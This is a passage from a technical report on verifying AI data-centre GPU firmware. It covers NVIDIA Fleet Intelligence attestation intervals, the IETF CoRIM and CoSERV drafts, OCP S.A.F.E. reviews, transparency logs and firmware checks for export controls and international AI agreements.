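If the investigation finds an attack, the operator has to assume it began soon after the last good report. If that report is from 09:00 on Monday and the first bad one is from 09:00 on Tuesday, the operator has to treat all the data the GPU processed in those 24 hours as possibly leaked, even if the attacker actually arrived just before the second report. More frequent reports therefore reduce both the risk and the amount of data in doubt.

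### What NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence records

NVIDIA offers owners, operators and cloud tenants a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects this kind of history. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server, and the agent sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA described the service as optional and the agent as read-only when it first announced the service, and has since released the agent's source code.

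NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists the data available for each server, including the driver version, the firmware version of each GPU, serial numbers, and the result and time of the latest integrity check. After a mismatch, the data can also include the records that differ. The integrity status can be "Verified", "Unverified", "Degraded", "Pending", "Unsupported" or "Unknown".

In NVIDIA's sample data, a server has the status "Verified" even though its overall attestation result is false and its nonce did not match. These are probably placeholder values, but a program that reads these reports should still check the overall result and the time of the last check as well as the status.

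The report shows only one integrity status for each server. A server that failed on Tuesday and passed on Wednesday would presumably appear as "Verified" on Thursday. An operator that wants a full history should save a copy of the report every day. The service also deletes data after 365 days by default, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

The service can also list the known vulnerabilities in a fleet. NVIDIA checks the driver and VBIOS versions that servers report against its security bulletins, then shows each CVE number, the number of affected machines and the version with the fix. This spares operators much of the work of doing this matching by hand. The list does not cover the BMC or other server firmware.

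Fleet Intelligence supports NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation*, attestation also applies only to systems that are not in confidential computing mode. Fleet Intelligence could not have detected the HBM3 mismatches or the failures at Google Cloud, because they affected Hopper GPUs.

The integrity check may also cover less firmware than the full check of a confidential GPU. NVIDIA's inventory data have fields for the VBIOS manifest but none for the driver manifest, which suggests that the service does not check the firmware that the driver loads.

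NVIDIA can sign an inventory report for auditors and other outsiders. The signature shows that NVIDIA's service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. An operator can limit a report to certain locations, groups or tags, so the signature does not show that the file covers the whole fleet. To check coverage, an auditor would have to compare the report's serial numbers with an independent list.

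### What can happen between two reports

NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives these intervals for the agent:

| Data | Default interval | Shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | 1 minute | 1 second |
| Inventory | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Attestation | 24 hours | 5 minutes |

Suppose a server attests at 09:00 every day. At 10:00, a dishonest administrator installs VBIOS 5.1, the version with the memory flaw, and restarts the server. The administrator copies data from the GPU's memory and has version 5.2 running again by 15:00. The reports from that morning and the next both match the reference values for 5.2.

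For a change at a random time, the chance that at least one report falls within it is:

p = min(1, d / T)

Here d is how long the change lasts and T is the time between reports. With daily reports, the chance that one falls within the five-hour change is 5/24, or about 21%. An administrator who knows the schedule can reduce this to zero by working between reports. At the shortest interval of five minutes, a report would fall within any change lasting at least five minutes, but the 125 servers in the earlier example would perform 36,000 checks a day instead of 125.

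The inventory and health data could reveal the change sooner, because the 11:00 inventory might list version 5.1 and both restarts would interrupt the health data. However, NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the agent as running on the host and reading the GPUs' data through NVIDIA's driver. An administrator who controls the host could falsify these data, whereas the GPU itself signs its attestation report.

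The administrator could also turn off attestation with a single setting. They could instead disconnect the agent from the service with the "unenroll" command described in NVIDIA's *Usage*, after which the agent sends nothing. A customer, or a government checking compliance with an agreement, should therefore treat a late report as a failure and require a new report after every restart.

Unlike the Fleet Intelligence agent, NICo is designed on the assumption that the machine is untrustworthy, and NVIDIA requires all monitoring to take place from outside it. This makes it harder for someone who controls the host to hide a restart, but the monitoring then depends on the BMC or whatever other component supplies the data.

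Operators can mute Fleet Intelligence alerts for a component, but only for the whole fleet at once. An operator that muted a component's alerts because of one faulty GPU would also stop receiving correct alerts about that component on every other GPU in the fleet.

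## 2022 to 2026: A common format and a common way to ask

To check every part of an AI server, a verifier needs separate software for each vendor's data. For NVIDIA's DGX B300, it has to read XML manifests for the GPUs, a binary format for the network cards and Intel's TCB Info files for the host processors. Each vendor also has its own web service and file-naming scheme.

The IETF is developing two standards to simplify the exchange of reference values and endorsements. CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a file format that any vendor can use to publish them. CoSERV (Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values) is a common way for a verifier to request them. Both are still drafts, but NVIDIA already publishes manifests for its network cards in an early version of CoRIM.

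### A container, modules and statements

Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, define a file with three layers:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Container | An identifier, a signature and, optionally, a validity period and links to related files |
| Module description | An identifier, a revision number and the organisations responsible for the hardware or firmware |
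| Statement | A link between an *environment* and its measurements |

The organisation that creates the file has to sign it, and others can add their own signatures to the same contents.

The environment is the part of a device that a statement is about. An author can identify it by class (such as a vendor and model), by instance (one individual device) or by group. If a server has eight identical network cards, the author can distinguish them by index number.

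The measurements can be hashes, version numbers, security version numbers, or flags for states such as debug mode and rollback protection. A missing flag means the state is unknown, so a verifier should not treat a missing debug flag as evidence that debug mode is off.

### Reference values, endorsed values and conditional endorsements

Three kinds of statement are mandatory for every CoRIM verifier to support:

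| Statement | When it applies | What the verifier does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value | The device reports the same value | Records that the vendor confirms the device's claim | The hash of VBIOS 5.2 is 8d1f |
| Endorsed value | The device belongs to the stated environment | Adds a fact that the device did not report | This GPU model has passed a certification test |
| Conditional endorsement | The device's state also meets a condition | Adds a fact that is true only in that state | A GPU with VBIOS 5.1 has a known flaw |

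The verifier records who made each claim. A reported version number starts with only the device's authority. If it matches the vendor's reference value, the verifier adds the vendor's authority. If nothing matches, the claim still has only the device's authority, and the verifier's owner decides how to handle it.

A conditional endorsement can have conditions for several environments at once, so a vendor could use one to approve a particular combination of driver firmware and VBIOS. NVIDIA's separate GPU manifests cannot do this, and neither can a CoRIM reference value, because it covers only one environment.

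### How a manifest can record a known flaw

For the hypothetical VBIOS 5.1 and its corrected successor, 5.2, the vendor could publish two conditional endorsements:

| Condition | Fact to add |
|---|---|
| The version is 5.1 | Known flaw: CVE-A |
| The version is 5.2 | No known flaws |

A GPU reports version 5.1 and a hash of 40b2. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It records both values as the GPU's own claims.
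2. It finds the vendor's reference values for 5.1. They match, so it records that the vendor confirms both claims.
3. It finds that the first condition holds and adds CVE-A to the record.
4. It applies its owner's policy, which might be to refuse any GPU with this flaw.

The GPU's firmware matches the reference values in the file, and the same file shows that the firmware is vulnerable. With NVIDIA's current GPU manifests, someone has to find out about the vulnerability from a security bulletin.

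Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example for a *series*, an ordered list of conditions in which the verifier stops at the first match, much as with Intel's TCB levels. Support for series is optional, so a vendor that wants every CoRIM verifier to process its warnings would have to use ordinary conditional endorsements.

A condition on the version number alone is risky because altered firmware could report version 5.2 and get the "no known flaws" result. The vendor can prevent this by requiring that the version claim have the vendor's authority. If the reference value for 5.2 includes both the version and the hash, a version claim from firmware with a different hash cannot get that authority.

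CoRIM also has no standard field for a CVE number. The example of Birkholz and colleagues adds a value named "cve" that is not in their list of measurement fields. A vendor would have to define it in a *profile*, a document that adapts CoRIM to a particular kind of device. A verifier that doesn't recognise a manifest's profile has to reject the whole manifest, so it could need separate support for two vendors that both use CoRIM.

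A statement of "no known flaws" is true only as of the date the vendor signed it. If someone finds a flaw in version 5.2 a month later, the vendor can reissue the module description with a higher revision number. This number changes only when the description changes, so a verifier can distinguish a correction to the manifest from an update to the firmware. A vendor could add a missing reference value the same way.

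The old file still has a valid signature, as with the Trusted Computing Group's manifests. CoRIM partly solves this by letting a file list the module descriptions that are currently active. A verifier with the newest list can ignore outdated descriptions, but a dishonest supplier could withhold that list. A short validity period would limit how long an old list could be used, but validity periods are optional.

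### Exact and minimum security version numbers

A CoRIM statement can require one exact security version number or set a minimum. Suppose a vendor's current firmware has number 7:

| Number the device reports | Statement requires exactly 7 | Statement requires at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No match | No match |
| 7 | Match | Match |
| 8 | No match | Match |

With the exact number, the vendor has to publish a new statement before devices with number 8 can pass, while with the minimum they pass immediately. Birkholz and colleagues define any number below the minimum as unsafe for normal use. A number that meets the minimum is acceptable even if it is not the newest.

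The exact form is better for describing a flaw that affects only some releases. If a vendor introduced a flaw in firmware number 7 and fixed it in number 8, a conditional endorsement for exactly 7 would identify the vulnerable devices, while a condition of at least 7 would also flag the fixed ones.

A minimum would also accept future releases that the verifier's owner has never examined, so it does not replace the hash comparison.

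### The ConnectX-7 manifest

In April 2025, the IETF's working group on attestation downloaded and decoded the CoRIM manifest for firmware version 28.39.4082 of NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card. At the time, the ConnectX-7 was the only product in NVIDIA's manifest service that used CoRIM.

The container has the identifier "ConnectX-7_28.39.4082" and holds one module description. That description's identifier combines a hardware code for the card with the same firmware version. It contains a single reference value statement with five measurements, which NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains:

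| Number | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000001 | Version 1.0.0 of the measurement list |
| 2 | A 64-byte hash | Boot level 1 firmware |
| 3 | A 64-byte hash | Boot level 2 firmware |
| 4 | A 64-byte hash | Boot level 3 firmware |
| 5 | A 64-byte hash | Boot level 4 firmware |

The first value is the version of the list's layout, not the firmware, so it stays the same when NVIDIA releases new firmware with the same layout. The firmware version appears only in the identifiers, and there is no security version number. A verifier can therefore check whether the card runs exactly this firmware, but it cannot enforce a minimum version.

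The working group found several problems:

- **There is no product class.** The statement identifies its environment only as "NVIDIA", and a reader has to infer the product from the identifiers elsewhere in the file. CoRIM statements are supposed to make sense on their own.
- **There is no profile.** The working group thought the manifest should name one.
- **The signing certificate is hard to find.** The manifest contains a link to it among the related files. The working group recommended putting the full certificate chain in the signature's header instead.
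- **The download has no caching information.**

The missing product class could cause errors in a verifier that stores statements from many manifests together. Two NVIDIA cards might both have a measurement number 2, and the statements would not show which hash belongs to which card. To avoid this, the verifier would have to keep each manifest separate and select the right one by its identifier.

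The signing certificate is valid for 15 years, from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2039. The decoded manifest has no separate validity period, so it could remain valid beyond the card's useful life. To withdraw the manifest, NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificate. But the working group describes the certificate as belonging to the signer of the ConnectX-7 manifests in general, so revoking it because of one flawed release would presumably also invalidate that signer's manifests for good releases.

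The working group also had to remove two outer labels from the file before its tool could read it. NVIDIA had used an older draft of CoRIM, and the IETF had dropped these labels in revision 07 the month before.

### What NVIDIA's network manifests cover now

NVIDIA has since extended CoRIM to more products. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists manifests for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, which covers both network devices in the DGX B300, the ConnectX-8 and the BlueField-3. All of these manifests are available from NVIDIA's manifest service, and NVIDIA also publishes the ConnectX ones with its firmware releases.

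However, these manifests follow revision 06 of the draft, from October 2024, which is six revisions behind the latest. NVIDIA says this may change when the IETF finishes the standard. Until then, a verifier written only for the latest revision may not be able to read them.

The ConnectX-8 manifest contains much more information than the one from 2025. According to NVIDIA, version 1.3.0 of the card's measurement list has 20 entries in use, and the manifest contains 17 of them. Those 17 include separate version numbers and security version numbers for the card's platform firmware and its network firmware.

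One entry records whether a debug token, which unlocks functions for engineers, is active or has been applied since the last reset. The manifest lists the value for no tokens, so a card with an active token fails the comparison. If someone uses a token and then turns it off, the card still fails until it is reset.

The three entries outside the manifest are a hash of hardware settings specific to the individual card, details of the debug token configuration and a set of minimum security version numbers. NVIDIA doesn't explain the minimum numbers, but they are probably the lowest that the card will still accept. If so, a verifier could use them to check whether an operator can roll the card back to vulnerable firmware. Comparison with the manifest would not check this, so the verifier's owner would have to set a separate rule.

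The verifier also needs to know which version of the list it is reading, because NVIDIA has changed the meaning of some entries:

| Version of the list | Entry 14 | Entry 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.0 | Reserved, with every bit set to 1 | Device identifiers |
| 1.2.0 | Debug tokens, with 0 for none | Reserved |
| 1.3.0 | Debug tokens, with 0 for none | Minimum security version numbers |

A verifier that applied the newer rules to a card with list 1.1.0 would wrongly treat debug tokens as active, because the entry means nothing in that version. The first measurement identifies the list's version, which prevents this mistake.

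NVIDIA's documentation does not show whether the manifest puts the security version numbers in CoRIM's dedicated field. In the ConnectX-7 manifest, NVIDIA stored the one value that was not a hash as raw data. If it stores the security version numbers the same way, a standard verifier can check only whether they are equal, because raw data does not indicate that a higher number is acceptable.

### How a CoSERV query works

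A CoRIM file is useful only if a verifier can find it. NVIDIA's service requires the exact name of a manifest, which the verifier has to construct or look up. In *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (2026), Howard, Fossati and colleagues propose a standard query that describes the device instead. It has three main parts:

| Part of the query | Choices |
|---|---|
| Kind of information | Reference values, endorsed values or *trust anchors*, such as the public key for checking a device's reports |
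| Devices | One or more classes, instances or groups |
| Form of the result | Individual statements, the original manifests or both |

A verifier can also request a manifest by its identifier. If several revisions exist for the same module description, the provider has to return the newest.

A class query suits reference values, since every card of the same model should have the same firmware hashes, while an instance query suits a key that belongs to one device. The query can also include the device's firmware version, which is necessary for processors such as AMD's, whose signing key depends on the version.

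In one of the examples by Howard and colleagues, a verifier requests reference values for a single class. The provider returns the original query with three additions:

1. A reference value with version 1.2.3 and a minimum security version number of 2.
2. An identifier for the key of the organisation responsible for that value.
3. An expiry time of 18:30:02 on 13 December 2030.

Including the original query lets the verifier confirm that the result answers its own request. Otherwise, an intermediary could substitute a genuine result that belongs to a different device.

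Each query can request only one kind of information, so a verifier that wanted reference values, endorsed values and trust anchors from five companies would have to send 15 queries. An *aggregator*, a service that collects data from many vendors, could reduce this to three, because one query can cover several classes.

To learn about known flaws, the verifier would request endorsed values, which include conditional endorsements. The result format has no place for a series, so a provider would have to convert each series into separate statements or send the original manifest. If the result lists no known flaws, the vendor may have found none or may not publish them in this format. The verifier can tell which only if the result includes an explicit statement such as "no known flaws".

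NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 manifest does not work well with class queries because it has no product class. The working group noted that software connecting the manifest to CoSERV would have to build a class identifier from the product name and perhaps the hardware code.

### Who signs the result

The organisation that answers the query signs the result. It can omit the signature if the result travels over a secure connection with no untrusted party in between.

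If this organisation is an aggregator, its signature shows only that it produced the result. The key identifier next to each statement names the responsible vendor, but a dishonest aggregator could put NVIDIA's identifier next to a false hash. The vendor's signature covers its whole manifest, so nobody can use it to check a single statement taken from the manifest.

A verifier that does not fully trust the aggregator can also request the original manifests. These keep the vendors' signatures, so the verifier can check the signatures and compare the manifests with the aggregator's statements. However, the verifier must then be able to read each vendor's format, which is one of the tasks the aggregator was supposed to remove.

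An aggregator also learns about its customers' hardware. Repeated queries could reveal which components a server contains and when its owner updates them. Queries that name individual devices pose a separate privacy risk, so Howard and colleagues suggest querying by group instead.

### How long a result stays valid

Every result has an expiry time, after which a verifier must not use any part of it. If the result contains a signed manifest with its own validity period, the result must expire no later than the manifest.

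Caches, servers that store copies of results for other users, can keep a result until it expires. In an example from Howard and colleagues, a result is valid for one hour. A cache may keep it for the full hour, while a customer's software may keep it for ten minutes before checking the cache again.

Suppose the provider creates this result at 12:00 and withdraws one of the reference values at 12:05. A customer who sends the same query at 12:40 can still receive the result from 12:00, with a valid signature. The provider can ask the cache's operator to delete the old copy, but a dishonest operator could ignore the request. Until 13:00, the customer might therefore accept firmware that matches the withdrawn value.

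The first working group draft of *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) included the time in every query. The current draft leaves it out so that identical queries always have the same encoding and a cache can reuse the result. This makes the service faster and cheaper, but the signed result no longer contains evidence that it was produced after the customer's request.

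The expiry time is therefore a security setting. A one-hour limit is much stricter than the 30 days Intel allows for its TCB Info files. The 2030 date in the earlier example is only an illustration. A real provider that chose such a distant date would let old reference values circulate for years.

### Where the two drafts stand

| | CoRIM | CoSERV |
|---|---|---|
| First working group draft | September 2022 | September 2025 |
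| Latest revision | 12, on 1 November 2026 | 07, on 6 July 2026 |
| Stage | Last call in the working group | Still under development in the working group |
| Draft expires | 5 May 2027 | 7 January 2027 |

CoRIM entered last call on 27 October 2025, according to the history on the IETF's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (2026) page. Last call is normally the final round of comments before a working group sends a document on for approval, but CoRIM was still in last call a year later.

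Michael Richardson, who is guiding CoRIM through the IETF's process, reviewed revision 08 in August 2025. Richardson considered it necessary and well designed, but also long and "quite complex/tedious". Nearly everyone who had implemented CoRIM had also helped write the document, and Richardson thought another implementation would help.

An independent implementation would be a good test of the specification because outside developers would have only the text, not the authors' knowledge of what it was meant to say. If they interpret a matching rule differently, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same device. A vendor can also adopt the format and still leave out information that other software needs, as happened with the ConnectX-7 manifest.

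A second reviewer, Fioccola (2026), rated revision 09 "Has Issues" in *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*. Fioccola's main concern was that the draft had no section on how organisations would deploy and manage CoRIM, including compatibility with older versions. Revision 12 still has no such section. Compatibility already matters because NVIDIA's manifests depend on an outdated revision.

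Fioccola also asked whether the authors had considered moving a whole section to a separate document. The working group had aimed to split the draft by March 2026 to make it more readable, but revision 12 is 162 pages long, about 64 of which describe how a verifier should process the files.

CoSERV is at an earlier stage. Its only listed implementation is a prototype by Veraison, an open-source project that also supports CoRIM. A specialist in HTTP, the protocol CoSERV uses for queries, received the draft for review in June 2026, according to the history on the IETF's *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (2026) page. Part of the format for trust anchors is still a placeholder marked "TODO", so a developer could not yet build a complete service from the draft.

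## 2023 to 2026: Checking firmware without relying on the vendor alone

CoRIM and CoSERV would make reference values easier to collect, but the vendor would still write the firmware, publish the values and decide when to announce a flaw. Comparing hashes would not expose a function the vendor had hidden in its firmware, by choice or under government pressure.

Outsiders can reduce reliance on the vendor by reviewing the firmware's source code, keeping public logs of the vendor's releases, or helping to produce the reference values. Reviews and logs are already in limited use. Joint reference values are a proposal for states that want to check each other's data centres.

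### Reviews that several customers can share

Many data-centre companies hire outside experts to audit their suppliers' firmware, but other customers rarely benefit from the results. In 2023, Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project, an industry body for sharing data-centre hardware designs, to create a common audit process called S.A.F.E. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's blog, said the whole industry would have access to short versions of the results.

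The rules are in the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023). They define three scopes, each of which includes the previous one:

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code and architecture | A password left in the code, or a way around secure boot |
| 2 | Boundaries between components | One part of a chip can take over a more trusted part |
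| 3 | Resistance to physical attacks | A disturbance to the chip's power supply makes it skip a signature check |

In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe cases from their reviews at the security company NCC Group. In one device, an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected environment let one exploit the other. In a Scope 3 review, they induced faults in a device's main chip to get past its firmware checks, and soon established that such attacks were plausible.

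Scope 3 is especially relevant to a customer who rents a server, because the operator has physical access to the machine. Different parts of one chip can have different scopes, such as Scope 3 for a processor's root of trust and Scope 2 for its ordinary cores.

The vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list and supplies source code, design documents and circuit diagrams. After the review, the vendor fixes what it can and the reviewer tests the fixes. The reviewer does not pass or fail the firmware. Kondziela and colleagues explain that a completed review shows only that someone examined the firmware by a standard method.

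Vendors' announcements can present a firmware review as a credential, as AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) does for its BMC firmware. Customers learn more from a review's list of flaws than from a statement that the product complies.

In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added a set of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D. They include rollback protection, firmware signatures that should withstand quantum computers, and measurements that an outsider can request through SPDM. If a device falls short, the reviewer documents whether it is still secure. This account comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which also advertises S.A.F.E. reviews by the testing company Keysight.

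### Using a short report in a verifier's decision

The vendor gets a detailed report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The public gets a *short-form report*, a machine-readable file that the reviewer signs. It gives the scope of the review, the vendor, the device and a hash of the firmware, then lists each flaw with a severity score and a brief summary.

In October 2023, Intel planned a live demonstration that would combine these reports with attestation. A verifier could use one as follows:

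1. Check the reviewer's signature and confirm that the reviewer is on the approved list.
2. Compare the hash in the short report with the measurement in the device's signed report.
3. Check that the scope includes the attacks that worry the verifier's owner.
4. Compare the listed flaws with the owner's limits.
5. Look for newer vendor bulletins, because the short report reflects only what the reviewer knew at the time.

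The second step requires both hashes to cover the same data. A device might measure each part of its firmware separately while the reviewer hashes the whole file. The hashes would then differ even for identical firmware, and the verifier would need the vendor's help to relate them.

In this hypothetical example, a reviewer has published a short report on VBIOS 5.2 but not on 5.1 or 5.3. The owner accepts only reviewed firmware whose flaws all score below 7.0:

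| VBIOS on the GPU | Vendor's manifest | Short report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Match | None | Refuse |
| 5.2 | Match | Match, with one flaw scored 4.8 | Accept |
| 5.3 | Match | None | Refuse |

This policy would catch an undeclared rollback from 5.2 to 5.1 but not one from 5.3 to 5.2, which would change the GPU's status from refused to accepted. It would also delay fixes, because customers could not use a corrected release until someone had reviewed it. An owner could instead accept an unreviewed release for a limited time if the previous release had a report.

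The framework requires a review of every production version. The reviewer of a follow-up release can concentrate on the differences, but vendors release firmware often. AMD was one of the first companies to try out a short report, for its MI300X GPU in 2023. AMD (2025) describes firmware release 25.02.04, from July 2025, and AMD (2026) describes release 25.06.10, from May 2026. One fix in the 2026 release corrects a false temperature reading. Even a small fix like this changes the hash, so a report on the 2023 firmware cannot match the newer release.

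Reviewers have examined firmware for several parts of an AI server:

| Product | Type of firmware | Date of the report or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI300X | GPU | October 2023 (prototype report) |
| SK hynix PE9010 | Drive | October 2023 |
| Caliptra | Root of trust | October 2023 |
| AMI Aptio Community Edition for AMD's Genoa processors | Server boot firmware | October 2024 |
| AMI MegaRAC Community Edition | BMC | December 2024 |
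| AMI MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 | BMC | October 2025 |

AMI links to its two reports from 2024 in the Open Compute Project's public repository, where device owners can look for reports by vendor, year and product. AMI's newest product lets server makers add their own extensions. A customised build would have a different hash, so AMI's report would not cover it.

### How much control the vendor keeps

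The reviewer publishes nothing unless the vendor asks. The vendor can keep a bad result private, and outsiders may never learn that the review took place, so a missing report is weak evidence either way.

A published report can also be incomplete. If a flaw will take a long time to fix, the vendor may leave it out of the report or hold back the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. A report published on 1 March with no listed flaws could omit a serious one until 30 May, even though Bryankel calls the short reports "unredacted".

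Some of the rules protect the reviewer's independence. Neither a company that the vendor controls nor an affiliate of a firm that sells exploits can review the vendor's firmware. New reviewers serve a one-year trial period. The Open Compute Project can suspend a reviewer for serious failures, such as losing its signing key or endorsing firmware with a fixed password. A reviewer can refuse to issue a short report if the vendor has not provided enough information. However, the vendor chooses the reviewer, which gives reviewers a commercial reason to keep vendors happy.

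### The 26 flaws in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and GPUs. It gives a chip its identity and measures its firmware, so every later comparison with reference values depends on it. Microsoft, which helped launch the project, hired NCC Group to review version 0.9 in August and September 2023.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists 26 vulnerabilities, all of which the Caliptra team fixed before publication. The reviewers examined the permanent boot code, the first changeable code and the firmware that runs afterwards. They tested whether an attacker could bypass the firmware check, silently drop a measurement, or use debug mode and still present a certificate traceable to the vendor. An attacker who could drop a measurement might get altered firmware accepted without forging a hash.

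The early date was important because nobody can update permanent boot code after the chip is made. The project's own developers had left 26 flaws unfixed in a component whose purpose is security, which is also a strong argument for outside review. But the parties already had ties to each other. NCC Group had helped design the S.A.F.E. process, and Microsoft, the client, was a founder of Caliptra.

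### Public logs of every release

A reviewer can examine only the firmware that the vendor supplies. A vendor could still build a special version for one data centre, sign a manifest for it and tell nobody else. A *transparency log* makes this harder to hide. The vendor adds the version and hash of each release to this public list, and nobody can change or delete an old entry without leaving evidence.

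The usual design combines the entries into a tree of hashes. For a log with four entries, the steps are:

1. h1 = H(entry 1), and likewise for h2, h3 and h4
2. h12 = H( h1 ‖ h2 ) and h34 = H( h3 ‖ h4 )
3. root = H( h12 ‖ h34 )

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends h4 and h12. The verifier calculates h3 itself, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and checks that the result equals the signed root. This proof needs about log₂(n) hashes for a log with n entries, or 20 for a million entries. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains all the old entries in their original order.

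A dishonest operator could show one list to the public and another to a chosen victim. To prevent this, independent organisations can compare the roots they receive and add their own signatures. A verifier would then accept a root only if enough of these organisations had signed it.

A verifier that requires both a matching manifest and an entry in the log would give these results:

| Change on the server | Result |
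|---|---|
| Firmware that the vendor signed but did not log | Refuse |
| A special version that the vendor did log | Accept, but outsiders can see an unexplained entry |
| An undeclared return from VBIOS 5.2 to 5.1 | Accept, unless the owner also sets a minimum version |
| A published release with an undiscovered flaw | Accept |

The second row depends on someone watching the log and asking about unfamiliar entries. To judge such an entry, outsiders need the hash and either the firmware image or its source code.

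A log can also help with outdated manifests, because a verifier with a recent copy of the log would see that VBIOS 5.2 exists. If the log also recorded known flaws, a vendor could not later deny when it disclosed one.

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in 2024 that runs AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers. Apple adds the measurements of each production release to a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers that attest that they are running a logged release. Apple also publishes the software images, including the code that starts the servers, for researchers to examine. Users still depend on Apple's chip to measure the software correctly.

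The public list in NVIDIA's manifest service is much weaker because it provides no proof that all customers see the same list or that NVIDIA has not removed an entry.

### Rebuilding firmware from its source

S.A.F.E. reviewers read source code, but the device runs the file that a compiler produces from it. If only the vendor can produce that file, customers have to trust that it came from the code the reviewers read.

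A *reproducible build* closes this gap. The vendor publishes the source code, the exact compiler version and the build instructions. Anyone can then compile the firmware and compare its hash with the vendor's, excluding the signature, which only the vendor can add. Small differences can spoil the comparison. For example, some compilers insert the current time into the file, so two builds of the same source code made a minute apart have different hashes.

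Even a match shows only that the file came from the published source. Caliptra's source code was open and still had 26 flaws. A compromised compiler could also insert the same hidden function into everyone's build.

Outsiders can't use the method on most GPU firmware because they lack the source code. NVIDIA could let a reviewer repeat the build in private and sign the resulting hash. Customers would then have to trust the reviewer, but would no longer have to rely on NVIDIA alone.

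### Minimum firmware versions in an export proposal

Governments may also want to check firmware to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes firmware that would stop an AI chip from working without a licence from a regulator. The check would then mainly need to guard against tampering by the chip's owner, since a smuggler would want to remove the restriction.

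Each licence names one chip and permits a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the regulator's signature, records the licence as used and counts down the remaining cycles. When none are left, it stops until it receives another licence.

An owner could avoid all this by installing older firmware that lacks the licence check. To prevent that, Petrie proposed an anti-rollback counter that sets a minimum firmware version, ideally with its value included in the chip's attestation report.

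With the minimum at version 7, a chip would treat these images as follows:

| Firmware image | Does it start? |
|---|---|
| Version 6, genuine, without a licence check | No |
| Version 7, genuine, with a flaw that lets the owner skip the check | Yes |
| Version 8, without a licence check, which an insider at the vendor signed secretly | Yes |
| Version 8, which the owner altered after the vendor signed it | No |

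A regulator could detect the insider's image by comparing its hash with a list of approved releases, as long as the measurement came from a part of the chip that the image did not control. But the flawed version 7 would be on that list. As Petrie pointed out, a single vulnerable release at or above the minimum could remain useful to attackers indefinitely on chips whose owners never raised the counter. A stolen signing key would be worse, because its holder could sign altered firmware with any version number.

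The design therefore leaves the vendor in a powerful position. Petrie recommended that auditors and researchers with no ties to the chip makers test the firmware, and that the licensing authority be someone other than a chip maker. He expected that existing chips could support the system within a year.

### Reference values from two states that distrust each other

An agreement between rival states would be harder to verify, because one side might not trust the company that designed the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. It proposes six layers of checks, including attestation by the chips.

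If the designer's reference values are not credible, they suggest that the two states create their own. Both sides would simulate a compliant start-up inside a protected environment that hides the inspected state's code. They only sketch this idea, but a procedure could look like this:

1. The two states agree on the hardware settings and the rules the firmware must follow.
2. The inspected state loads its firmware into the protected environment, where agreed tests check it against the rules.
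3. The environment simulates the start-up and calculates the measurements a real chip should report.
4. It releases the measurements but not the code, and both states sign them.
5. Inspectors compare reports from the real chips with these values.

An undeclared update would then cause a mismatch, even if the vendor had signed both the new firmware and a manifest for it. Changing the reference values would require both states' signatures, so either state could delay an urgent security fix by refusing to sign.

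The protected environment needs hardware that both states trust, which may be hard to find when a chip's designer is not trusted. The simulation also has to reproduce the chip's measurements exactly. A memory repair like the one on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs could cause a mismatch the simulation did not predict.

A dishonest designer could also build a chip that always reported the agreed values, whatever firmware it ran. Baker and colleagues therefore propose taking apart a random sample of chips, scanning them layer by layer and comparing them with the declared design. If a fraction f of the chips contain a hidden circuit and inspectors examine k chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

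p = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors would need to sample 230 for a 90% chance of including at least one altered chip. The inspection destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each the sample would cost $6.9 million, excluding laboratory work. If the design put a hidden circuit in every chip, inspectors would need only one chip, but they would still have to recognise the circuit, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers.

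### Showing that firmware stayed in place between checks

Even a trustworthy report covers only one moment. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware was present the whole time. The table applies them to the earlier example of a dishonest administrator who changes a GPU's firmware for five hours between two daily reports:

| Method | If the firmware is altered and unsigned | If it is the genuine but vulnerable VBIOS 5.1 |
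|---|---|---|
| Secure boot that nobody can turn off | It does not start | It starts |
| A hardware counter that rises whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware | The counter rises | The counter stays the same |
| Attestation at random times with a short deadline | A request during the five hours exposes it | A request during the five hours exposes it |
| An electricity meter outside the chip | The restarts may be visible | The restarts may be visible |

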